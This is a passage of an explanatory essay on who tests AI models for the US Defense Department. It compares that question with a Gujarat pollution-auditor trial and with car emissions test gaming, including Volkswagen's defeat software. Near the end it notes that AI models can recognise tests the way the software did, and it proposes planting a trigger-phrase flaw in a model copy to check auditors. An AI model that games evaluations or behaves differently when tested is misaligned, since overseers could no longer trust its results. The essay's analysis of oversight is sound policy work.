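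The ceiling is the most a company can receive. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a copy of the public record of OpenAI's award, lists only $1,999,999 committed as of March 2026, or 1% of the ceiling. The other 99% depended on later decisions by the department, so OpenAI could gain far more by pleasing the department than it had initially been promised.

### How a prototype leads to a production award

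The department announced OpenAI's award as a fixed-amount prototype "other transaction agreement". Section 4022 of title 10 of the US Code authorises these agreements, which fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for ordinary government purchases. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* described all four awards as contracts for an undetermined quantity of services, but the official notice is better evidence of the form of OpenAI's award.

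Congress created these agreements partly to attract companies that find ordinary government contracts too slow or burdensome. The two sides can negotiate almost everything, including the payment milestones. In a fixed-amount agreement, they set the price in advance and usually divide it into payments tied to milestones.

The choice of milestone determines the company's incentives. Suppose a $5 million milestone requires the company to deliver a safety test report. The company gets the money whatever the report contains, so it has no reason to inflate the results, but it also has little reason to look hard for problems. If the payment instead depends on a test score of 80, the company has an incentive to reach that score by whatever method is cheapest.

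The larger reward is a follow-on production award, which the department can give the company that built the prototype without holding a new competition, according to Defense Acquisition University's *Prototype Other Transactions*. To do so, the department must have awarded the prototype agreement competitively and included a provision for follow-on production, and the company must have "successfully completed" the prototype. The public record lists OpenAI's prototype agreement as competitively awarded.

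An official can find successful completion in any one of three ways:

- The work met the project's key technical goals.
- The work satisfied the success metrics written into the agreement.
- The work produced a particularly favourable or unexpected result that justifies moving to production.

The official who approves the award must put this finding in writing. The university's summary of the rules includes no requirement for an independent evaluation. The official can use the department's own trials and the experience of people who tried the prototype, but the company that built it will often hold most of the test results.

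The third route is the least strict because nobody has to define the favourable result in advance. A team that measures ten different things about a prototype has ten chances of a lucky result, just as a developer does by running a noisy test ten times. An official who hears only about the best result may reasonably conclude that the project has succeeded.

Timing adds to the problem because a company can ask an official to declare success when its results happen to look best, much like the developer in Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas's model who can stop whenever the evidence is favourable. The official may declare success before the project ends, and for one part of it while others are unfinished, which lets the department use that software without waiting for the rest.

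The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for an augmented-reality headset, more than a hundred times OpenAI's ceiling. A production agreement of this type can only follow a successfully completed prototype, so the Army must have treated the prototype as a success. Hardware and software problems then delayed the programme. The Army scaled it back and planned a new competition for the next version, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO does not attribute the problems to the Army judging the prototype too leniently.

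### What GAO found about oversight

The Defense Department's spending commitments under these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025, the defense secretary made them the default for programmes on the department's software acquisition track.

GAO found that other transaction agreements carry more risk than ordinary contracts because they do not always include standard protections. Under an ordinary contract, the government can cancel on its own but the contractor generally cannot. Some of these agreements let the contractor withdraw without the government's consent. Ordinary contracts can also require more data on costs, and one official told GAO that they make it easier to involve the department's auditors. This raises p in the deterrence formula, although these auditors check prices and not the behaviour of AI models.

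Much therefore depends on the individual official who negotiates the agreement. One part of the department told GAO that it had turned down some requests for production agreements because it lacked experienced staff. Officials also worried that there might be too few experienced staff if demand grew and the department cut its acquisition workforce.

The Defense Department does not know how many of its prototypes led to production. It tracks production agreements, but not the ordinary contracts that follow from a prototype. It listed 48 such contracts in a manual count for fiscal year 2023, but GAO found that only seven were production contracts that followed from a prototype. The department therefore lacks a complete list of the prototypes it judged successful, which it would need to check how often those judgements were right.

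Department officials defended using this form of agreement for early work. Several programmes saved months, and officials valued negotiating terms directly with suppliers. But ten of the 18 weapon programmes GAO examined had switched or planned to switch to ordinary contracts for production, partly for the extra protection. The department accepted GAO's two recommendations, both for better records. GAO did not examine safety tests, and because it sampled weapon systems, its findings apply to the AI agreements mainly because those agreements use the same legal form.

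### What the released files show

Reporters at The Intercept sued for the AI agreements under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the original 2025 agreements and later amendments. The government redacted the descriptions of new deliverables it added as the project grew. No passage The Intercept has published from the files makes a payment depend on a safety score.

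The published passages show that the department planned to learn a lot from its suppliers. All four companies agreed to brief it on how their models perform and to comment on its AI strategy. They also agreed to hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict the dangers of their own future products.

According to the agreements, the department asks the companies for forecasts because they have advanced methods for forecasting risk and can see what is coming next, so they can help it avoid "strategic surprise". That is a sensible reason to ask them. A forecast also has no pass mark, so a company can complete the exercise whatever it predicts.

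But a forecast can influence which dangers the department later tests for. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Biddle that the companies' forecasts so far had little evidence behind them and tended to emphasise risks that served the companies' interests, such as an AI arms race. A supplier that directs attention to distant catastrophes may face fewer questions about whether its current model misreads intelligence reports.

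The department may in turn give the companies benchmark datasets (sets of test questions) for its own military uses. A developer needs realistic examples to build a useful product, and public tests are a poor measure of performance on military work. But if the department later uses the same questions to decide whether the prototype succeeded, the company will have had a chance to practise on them. The department could avoid this by testing the prototype on a second set that it keeps to itself.

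A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement covered use on classified networks and added company engineers who would work alongside military staff. It also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. Biddle found no such section in the released files for Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that those companies' agreements have no oversight terms, because the government had not yet handed over the ones for classified networks.

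OpenAI moved onto classified networks eight months into the project, through a change to its existing agreement. At the end of March, the public record still listed that agreement as a prototype. A supplier can apparently get its product into wider military use before anyone formally finds the prototype successful, which would make the three-part test less of a barrier than it seems.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

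The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of OpenAI's agreement, numbered P00003, that required the company to test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". That version defines these as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". A refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines.

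OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the final agreement contains this wording. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had never agreed to it, and that the file appeared to be an earlier draft in which the department had proposed the phrase. OpenAI says it rejected the wording and the department removed it.

The Intercept had reasons to think otherwise. It had asked only for final, signed documents, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, indicates that the company agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the disputed file was the signed contract. Hours later, after reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that answer. Days later, the lawyer said the file was not the final version and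 that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. This is narrower than OpenAI's denial, because it doesn't rule out an earlier agreement that the two sides have since replaced. The agreement of 27 February has a task with the same heading about testing mission models, but the government redacted all the text beneath it. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT.)

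The company refused the wording the department wanted if OpenAI's account is right, and accepted it if the lawyer's first answer was right. The final version of P00003 should show which is right once the government releases it. Either way, the file is evidence of what the department asked for.

#### What a refusal measure would reward

A military customer has good reasons to want fewer refusals, because a model that keeps refusing an analyst's lawful work on weapons is of little use to the department. The public version of ChatGPT refuses to help rank targets for drone strikes, and such an analyst will run into many safeguards designed for the general public.

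A refusal rate doesn't distinguish mistaken refusals from correct ones. Suppose testers give a model 1,000 requests and it refuses 60, of which 40 are legitimate and 20 are ones it should refuse. A careful developer could cut the rate from 6% to 2% by fixing the 40 mistakes, but a careless one could reach the same 2% by weakening every safeguard until the model refuses only 20 requests, even if some of those are legitimate.

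If the pass mark is 1%, the model may refuse only ten requests, so even the careful developer's model has to answer at least ten that it should refuse. A pass mark that low rewards making the model less safe. The word "minimal" sets no number, so someone has to decide what refusal rate is low enough.

The rate also depends on which questions the test includes. If the test omits the 20 improper requests, a perfectly careful model and a model with no safeguards both score 0%. A model that gives a useless answer instead of declining may also count as having complied. A better test would report both the share of legitimate requests that the model refuses and the share of improper requests that it carries out, so that a developer could not improve its result just by removing safeguards.

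Claude Gov, an earlier military model that Anthropic built for classified networks, illustrates what such a measure might penalise. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), relying partly on private sources, reports in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that the model still refused some requests and had separate monitoring programs that could block a request or flag it for later review. If testers counted every blocked request as a refusal, Anthropic could improve its score by having the monitors only flag requests. Later review might be acceptable for a badly worded query, but it would come too late to stop an airstrike.

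Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. The published text doesn't establish that, because it gives neither a number nor a list of requests the model should still refuse. It also doesn't link the refusal rate to payment. The phrase describes the product OpenAI was supposed to test and refine, so a high refusal rate could have counted as a failure to deliver, but this is an inference.

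### Who should test the models

The arguments for relying on the companies are expertise and speed. CDAO said in its announcement that the companies lead the development of the most advanced models and pioneer work on their benefits and risks. The department told DefenseScoop in 2025 that it would itself assess the models' risks in military use as part of the prototype work. It said it was managing risk throughout, but declined to explain how or to say whether anyone had vetted the models before the awards.

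Khlaaf argued that independent assessment of a supplier's claims has long been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. She said such work usually takes much longer than the department took to make the awards, and that the department had recently halved the size of its central office for operational testing. She also rejected the idea that it is safe to experiment first and test later, since a company might train a model on military data that outsiders could then extract from the model's answers.

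Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was happy for staff to experiment with the models. But he wanted both the companies' internal results and the government's own tests before anyone used the models in operations. He also asked whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because the government could do much more with those than with ordinary access. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. When asked about testing for the department, it gave no details and pointed to its own safety testing, a certificate for its management system and its models' rankings on public leaderboards.

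Shanahan's combination seems the most practical of these options because neither side has all the necessary knowledge. The companies know how to get the most out of their models, and the department knows what its staff will use them for and what happens if they fail. In March 2026, after criticism of the classified deal, Sam Altman of OpenAI acknowledged that the company did not yet fully understand which safeguards secure use would require, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. He said OpenAI and the department would work this out step by step.

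Government testing would not solve everything, because the department may not want what the public wants. The deterrence formula assumes that the payer wants to catch an unsafe product, but here the payer also wanted a model with fewer restrictions. When Anthropic refused to allow its models on classified networks without a contractual ban on domestic spying and autonomous weapons, the department labelled it a supply-chain risk. A federal judge overturned the decision in August 2026, but by then other suppliers had seen that the department could punish them for insisting on limits.

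Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, has observed that contracts are increasingly replacing laws in setting the rules for military AI. The university's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) summarises her concern that this "regulation by contract" may be poorly suited to questions like surveillance and autonomous weapons. A contract binds only the two parties, and either may prefer to keep its terms secret.

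The department made agreements with eight companies for classified networks in May 2026. One of them, Reflection, had not yet publicly released a model, so outsiders had nothing to test. Having several suppliers could still strengthen the department's position by making it easier to drop one that misreports its results. That raises F, the penalty for a false pass, on top of any liability for false claims.

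However, the department can replace a poor supplier only if it knows which one is poor. In a July letter to the defense secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the department had given Congress and the public no meaningful details about testing or safeguards (Warren, 2026). She noted that in its announcement, the department cited only usage as evidence of success, with more than 1.3 million employees producing tens of millions of prompts. A model that never refuses and is always confidently wrong could produce the same figures. Warren asked what tests the department itself runs to compare the accuracy of different companies' models on the same task.

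## An experiment in Gujarat that changed who chose and paid the auditor

An outside auditor may be no stricter than a company's own testers if the company chooses and pays the auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat relied on such auditors to measure factory pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed who chose and paid the auditor at about half of 473 plants, picked at random, and sent other people to remeasure the pollution.

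### How plants bought their audits

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced India's first system of outside environmental audits in response to a belief that the board's inspections were failing. Each plant with high pollution potential had to hire a certified audit firm every year. The auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent the readings to the plant and the board.

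A plant's permission to keep operating depended on its audit. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, and one whose audit showed a violation risked a fine or closure. To pass, a plant had to be within the legal limit for each pollutant, and it paid the auditor who took the readings.

The rules required audit teams to have technical degrees and renew their certificates every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the board strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. But auditors and plant owners told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, while a real audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000. At these prices, many auditors can't have been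 taking all the measurements.

Greenstone (2013) writes in a policy brief that the board didn't trust the audits enough to base strong sanctions on them. Factory owners asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the board wasn't using them, but they lost. According to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials of public policy, the board approached researchers for help in 2009.

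### Four changes at once

The trial covered small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The 240 plants in the control group went on hiring auditors as before. For the other 233, the researchers and the board changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
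- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew the odds but got no warning of a visit. The colleges never audited this class of plant themselves, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

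At the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of control plants. Auditors had not been told this could happen, and the results did not affect anyone's pay. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at 408 plants across the two groups.

### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for suspended particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At the control plants, auditors reported 93% of readings as within the limit, and 73% fell between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks put only 19% in that band and found 59% above the limit.

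The back-check readings didn't bunch just under the limit as the auditors' readings did. They would have if plants had cleaned their smoke just enough to comply, or if the government had set the limit where most plants already were. Plants may have run their filters properly for the auditors, who came by appointment, and not for the back-checkers, who came unannounced. That could explain some of the gap, but not why the back-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Some auditors apparently wrote down a number just under the limit for plants that were much cleaner, presumably because inventing a reading cost less than taking one.

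The pattern also appeared across the other air and water pollutants. Adding up the estimates that Duflo and colleagues give for all pollutants produces these shares of readings within the legal limit:

| | Auditor's report | Back-check |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 85% | 56% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 67% | 62% |

The gap between report and back-check fell by roughly 80%, from 29 percentage points to about 5. It nearly disappeared for air pollutants and fell by about 60% for water pollutants. Auditors still put 39% of the particle readings at assigned plants in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

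About three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, which could distort the comparison if the missing plants differed between the groups. When the researchers reweighted the data to make the plants that filed resemble the whole sample, the fall in false reports shrank from 23 points to 19. The main finding holds, though the reweighting accounts only for known characteristics.

Nine audit firms worked in both groups at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it. This comparison rules out the explanation that honest firms signed up for the new scheme and dishonest ones stayed away. It also suggests that a firm's reputation doesn't reliably predict what it will report when its client can replace it.

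### Cleaner water from the dirtiest plants

Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less, with average pollution in the final survey 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the control plants. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. In the back-checks, a common measure of organic waste in water had a standard deviation of 203 milligrams per litre, and the usual limit was 30. If that pollutant also fell by 0.30 standard deviations, it fell by about 61 milligrams per litre, or about twice the limit.

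The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The plants that reduced their pollution were mostly so far above the limit that even a large cut left them in violation.

The board's penalties explain much of this. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. For readings above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. A plant slightly over the limit therefore risked little from a truthful report. The board had also cited 12% of the plants for water violations in the year before the trial, but under 3% for air violations. Auditors reported air pollution much more honestly after the reform, but it did not fall measurably. In the deterrence formula, the reform raised d, and plants responded where F was already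 high.

The pollution result is less secure than the result on false reports. A handful of control plants with extremely high readings contribute a lot to it, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimated fall from 0.21 standard deviations to 0.11. The researchers argue against capping them because those plants had a history of violations and their other samples were also dirty. That seems right, but the size of the benefit then depends on a few very bad plants.

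Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions, including an incomplete estimate of what the plants spent on cleaning up.

### What the package hides

Every plant in the reformed group got all the changes in force that year, so the trial cannot show which of them mattered. The sample was too small to test them one at a time. The 80% figure comes from the end of the second year, when accuracy pay was also in force, so it reflects all four changes together.

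The researchers expected the changes to depend on one another. If a plant can still pick its auditor, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and only back-checks discourage it. With a central pool but no random assignment, the plant can still shop for a lenient auditor. If assignment is random but the fee is low, the auditor can't afford to do the work. If the fee is higher but there are no back-checks, the auditor can pocket the extra money or share it with the plant.

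The fees support the last of these points. The researchers estimated that taking real measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit than inventing the numbers, while the new scheme paid about 21,000 more than the old price. Even in the second year, the least accurate auditors earned 17,500 rupees less than the most accurate ones. On these averages, an auditor who cared only about that year's income would still have earned more by inventing the numbers. Many evidently took real measurements anyway, perhaps because they feared losing their place in the scheme or their certificate. The board could strike off dishonest auditors before the trial, but the back-checks gave it a way to find them.

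The accuracy pay is the only component whose effect can be partly separated from the others, because it started a year later. The pollution that auditors reported at the assigned plants had been falling, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. It then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, with no matching jump in the control group. Since auditors usually reported too little pollution, the higher readings were probably more accurate.

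But that January the scheme also grew from 18 audit firms to 27, and the researchers showed each auditor its first-year score to demonstrate the pay formula. An auditor who had just learned how far its readings were from the back-checks might have become more careful without any bonus. Control plants also had no back-checks in the first year, so the comparison uses what auditors reported, not how accurate they were. Accuracy pay probably helped, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the package as a whole.

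The formula also averaged the differences between an auditor's readings and the back-checks across pollutants, so a reading that was too high could cancel out one that was too low. A buyer copying the scheme could avoid this by ignoring the direction of each error, but random day-to-day variation would then count against honest auditors too.

### Why extra inspections achieved less

The same four economists ran a second experiment in Gujarat alongside the first and published the results five years later in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). The experiment doubled the rate at which the board's own staff inspected a randomly selected group of plants. J-PAL's summary of the design, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, describes a sample of 960 plants, 481 of which got the extra inspections. Each of these was guaranteed one visit in the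 first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits in all.

Doubling inspections increased compliance only slightly. The researchers attributed this to poor targeting, because the experiment required the board to assign the extra visits at random. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it focused on those it expected to be dirtiest, which might get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants got less than one. The random visits usually went to plants that were unlikely to face a heavy penalty whatever the inspector found.

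Duflo and colleagues then used the experiment to build a model of the board's choices. In their simulations, inspections that the board chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure depends on the model, whereas the experiment directly measured the small effect of the extra inspections.

The audit trial assigned auditors to plants at random so that a plant couldn't choose a friendly one, while the inspection experiment picked which plants to check at random, which stopped the board from using what it knew. A payer with many suppliers could reasonably assign auditors at random and still send extra inspectors to the suppliers it suspects. In most models that support random inspection, the payer can't tell the suppliers apart beforehand, but the board could tell plants apart, at least roughly.

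According to the 2018 paper, the board still had poor information, and better monitoring would have reduced pollution further. Honest audits could supply some of the missing information and help the board decide where to send its inspectors.

### What the regulator did next

The board adopted much of the reform. 3ie, which funded part of the study, reports that the board's leaders approved changes to the audit scheme in 2012 and that the revised scheme of January 2015 cites the findings. Under the new rules, auditors are randomly assigned and their work is double-checked, according to J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. The release calls these changes "part of" what the trial tested, so the state apparently did not adopt the whole package. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that the board adopted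 the idea of setting the fee in advance.

These accounts come from organisations that funded or promoted the study. There doesn't seem to be any independent measurement of how many false reports auditors have filed since 2015. This matters because the trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. A regulator would need to check the back-checkers' work occasionally to detect such collusion.

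India introduced national Environment Audit Rules on 29 August 2025. Before then, it had no formal national criteria for certifying outside auditors, according to Enviliance's *India Publishes Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to Certify Third-Party Auditors*. A summary on the legal information site TaxTMI describes random allocation of audits, a ban on conflicts of interest, and penalties that include barring an auditor from the work. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility. Random assignment was only one of the four changes in the Gujarat trial, so it would also help to know who sets the fee under the national rules and whether anyone repeats the auditors' readings.

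### When a second visit can't settle the matter

The trial depended on pollution being unusually easy to check, since a chimney emits a definite quantity of particles that a second team can measure. Emissions vary from day to day, so one mismatch proves little, but a large average gap across hundreds of readings is hard to explain away.

Some AI safety results can also be checked by repeating the test. If an auditor reports that one version of a model refuses 950 of 1,000 listed requests for dangerous help, a second team can send the same requests to the same version and count the refusals. This is easier than climbing a chimney to repeat a measurement ten days later. Most of the Gujarat scheme would transfer to a test like this.

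For dangerous abilities, a disagreement between two teams is harder to interpret. If the auditor gets the model to complete a dangerous task in 10% of attempts and the back-checker manages 40%, the auditor may be dishonest or just less skilled. If the auditor gets the higher result, an auditor paid for accuracy would lose money for finding a danger that the back-checker missed. A payer could reduce this problem by rewarding any dangerous result that another team can reproduce from the auditor's notes. But another team cannot confirm in the same way that a model lacks an ability, which is what a developer seeking approval wants to show.

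Scoring rules pose a different problem because the result can depend mostly on the rule, as it did with METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. A back-check could confirm that an auditor had applied its rule correctly but couldn't establish which rule gives the true answer. A back-check also couldn't test a claim such as Anthropic's that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models, because there is no measurement to repeat.

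Random assignment and central payment don't require a true value to check results against, because an evaluator has less reason to please a developer that can't dismiss it. However, Duflo and colleagues doubt that better pay would have changed much without back-checks, and their trial didn't test random assignment alone. Where back-checks are impossible, the payer therefore has to rely on measures that nobody has tested separately, with no easy way to see whether they are working.

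A lottery would also matter much less for AI evaluations if only two or three evaluators could do the work. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, any of which could measure a textile plant's waste water with standard equipment. The researchers also suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing. The same probably applies to an evaluator that has to learn a developer's internal systems. The bunching that exposed the Gujarat auditors was visible only because there were hundreds of plants, and a few models a year from a few developers would rarely produce a visible pattern.

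Instead of back-checking an auditor's results, a payer can test the auditor on a case where the payer already knows the right answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2012 theoretical paper by Rahman in which the principal secretly changes something and checks whether the agent reports it. A payer could train a known flaw into a copy of a model, such as a habit of helping with dangerous requests that contain a certain phrase, and give that copy to the auditor along with ordinary ones. An auditor who keeps missing planted flaws is either careless or not looking. The test has a limit, because an auditor could find every planted flaw and still miss a kind that nobody thought to plant.

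## Car emissions tests arranged by the manufacturer

Repeating a measurement exposes an auditor who makes up numbers, but not a manufacturer that designed its product to do well on that measurement. Before 2015, European carmakers sold millions of cars designed this way, mostly legally, and Volkswagen sold others that broke the law.

### How a model got its approval

A carmaker needs type approval before it can sell a new model in the European Union. An authority in one member state approves the design after tests on a few cars, and the maker can then sell the model in every member state. Before the reforms made after 2015, the maker could apply to whichever national authority it preferred, so a strict authority risked losing work to a more lenient one. For the tests, the maker either chose and paid a technical service, which is a testing firm that the authority had designated, or ran them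 in its own laboratory with a witness present.

For the emissions test, a driver drove the car on rollers through the New European Driving Cycle, a fixed sequence of speeds lasting just under 20 minutes. Regulators had last amended the cycle in the 1990s, so engineers knew exactly when each acceleration would come.

Both approval to sell a car and money depended on the test result. For pollutants such as nitrogen oxides (NOx), the law set a limit, and a maker could not sell a model that exceeded it. For carbon dioxide (CO2), a 2009 law set a target for the average emissions of each maker's new cars, with fines for exceeding it. Since 2019 the fine has been €95 per car for each gram per kilometre over the target, so a maker that sells a million cars and is one gram over owes €95 million. Many countries also tax cars by their official CO2 figure, so a low figure helps to sell the car.

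### Lawful ways to a better figure

Before the laboratory test, engineers measure how strongly air and tyres slow the car by letting it coast on a track and timing how quickly it loses speed. The laboratory then sets its rollers to the same resistance. Under the old rules, the manufacturer supplied these values. It could coast a specially prepared car with hard, low-resistance tyres on a very smooth track, so that the rollers were set to a lower resistance and the engine had less work to do in the test.

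The laboratory rules also gave the manufacturer some leeway. The room could be anywhere from 20 to 30°C, and a warm engine burns less fuel. The manufacturer could start with a full battery, so the engine did less work to charge it, and could declare a CO2 value up to 4% below the measured one. The air conditioning stayed off throughout the test.

*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) cites one estimate that the coasting values explained more than a third of the gap between official and real emissions, and another that laboratory tolerances explained more than half. Independent organisations measured higher resistance values than the manufacturers had submitted.

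None of this required a false statement, so the penalty F in the deterrence formula was zero and an auditor had no breach to find. These practices also put honest makers at a disadvantage, because a rival with less realistic figures could meet its CO2 target more cheaply.

### A gap that grew for fifteen years

*From Laboratory to Road* is a series by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. The 2019 edition combines data from drivers' fuel logs, company fuel cards and magazine road tests for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. On average, real CO2 emissions exceeded the official figure by 8% for cars from 2001 and by 39% for cars from 2017.

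Tietge and colleagues also estimate real emissions across the EU from logs that drivers keep on the German website Spritmonitor. The table shows every second year, with the gap calculated from the other two columns.

| Year | Official CO2 (g/km) | Estimated CO2 on the road (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2003 | 166 | 181 | 9% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
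| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Carmakers met the 2015 target of 130 g/km two years early, while their new cars were emitting about 166 g/km on the road.

The binding targets probably did make cars more efficient. Road emissions fell by only 2 g/km in the six years to 2007, then by 17 g/km in the following ten. Fuel prices may explain part of the faster decline. Over the same ten years the official figure fell by 40 g/km, so manufacturers got credit for more than twice the improvement they achieved on the road.

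Drivers who log their fuel use may not be typical, which could shift the level of the gap but can hardly explain why it grew in all 15 data sources. The Spritmonitor results also closely match those of a German household survey designed to be representative. The gap tended to jump when a maker launched a new version of a model. Drivers don't suddenly change their habits at a launch, which suggests that the jumps came from how makers prepared cars for the test.

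Growth stopped after 2015. Tietge and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that carmakers had already met their target and may have used up most of the flexibility in the rules, but can't tell which mattered most.

#### Who paid for it

According to Tietge and colleagues, the gap cost an average driver about €400 a year in unexpected fuel bills. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, nevertheless conclude from simulations based on European car data that car buyers were not the main losers.

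In Reynaert and Sallee's model, inflated ratings lead some buyers to choose the wrong car. But makers also spend less on fuel-saving technology, and competition leads them to pass part of that saving on in lower prices. Under a wide range of assumptions, buyers gain more from the lower prices than they lose from the inflated ratings. In a summary of an earlier version, Reynaert and Sallee estimated that the gain from lower prices was roughly ten times the harm from mistaken choices. Buyers can gain overall even though drivers did pay the extra €400, because most of the other cars on sale had inflated figures too.

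The result covers only buyers, but the extra CO2 harms everybody. Governments also lose revenue. Tietge and colleagues cite an estimate that 11 European countries lost about €10 billion in tax in 2016 alone. Reynaert and Sallee also found that a CO2 policy roughly triples what one maker gains by inflating its figures while its rivals stay honest, so tying a reward to the test gave every maker a much stronger reason to exploit it.

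### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen went beyond the lawful methods by installing software in diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. The software used signals such as speed, running time and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. In ordinary driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's summary, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Running the controls fully all the time would have used more fuel or more of the fluid that neutralises NOx, depending on the system.

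Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the ICCT, used portable instruments to measure emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* says this 2014 work raised the questions that led regulators to the software.

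Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults and recalled cars for an update, but California's regulator retested them and still found high emissions. The company admitted the truth only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. Carpenter and Ezell's point about drug companies also applied to Volkswagen, because it needed the same regulators to approve its next products.

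EPA issued Volkswagen a notice of violation on 18 September 2015, covering model years 2009 to 2015. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* put the number of US cars affected at roughly 482,000. Volkswagen acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion, or about $30,000 per car, to settle US claims over its two-litre diesel cars. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. German prosecutors fined it €1 billion in 2018, or roughly €90 for each car affected worldwide.

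If the software was worth as much as $3,000 a car to Volkswagen and the penalty was $30,000 a car, the deterrence formula requires a pd of at least 3/33, or about 9%. Nobody at Volkswagen could have foreseen the exact penalty, but a large one was always possible in the US. The company probably thought its chance of being caught was close to zero, and it wasn't caught for seven model years.

#### Why the approval test couldn't find it

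The cars did meet the emissions limits during the test, so a back-check would have confirmed the result every time, and d was zero. The remedies used in Gujarat would also have failed, because even an honest auditor would have put the car on the rollers, followed the prescribed speeds and recorded a pass.

US regulators already checked cars more than European ones did. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reports that Uwe Tietge of the ICCT credited years of independent tests on cars in use for the smaller US gap between official and real-world fuel consumption. Such tests catch a manufacturer that sends a specially prepared car for approval, because the inspector tests an ordinary customer's car. But customers' Volkswagens had the same software as the cars sent for approval, so they also passed when inspectors ran the standard test cycle.

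Tests on public roads finally exposed the software. The speeds followed no published pattern and the driver turned the steering wheel, so the software treated each trip as ordinary driving. AI models that can recognise a test pose a similar problem for evaluators.

### What regulators added

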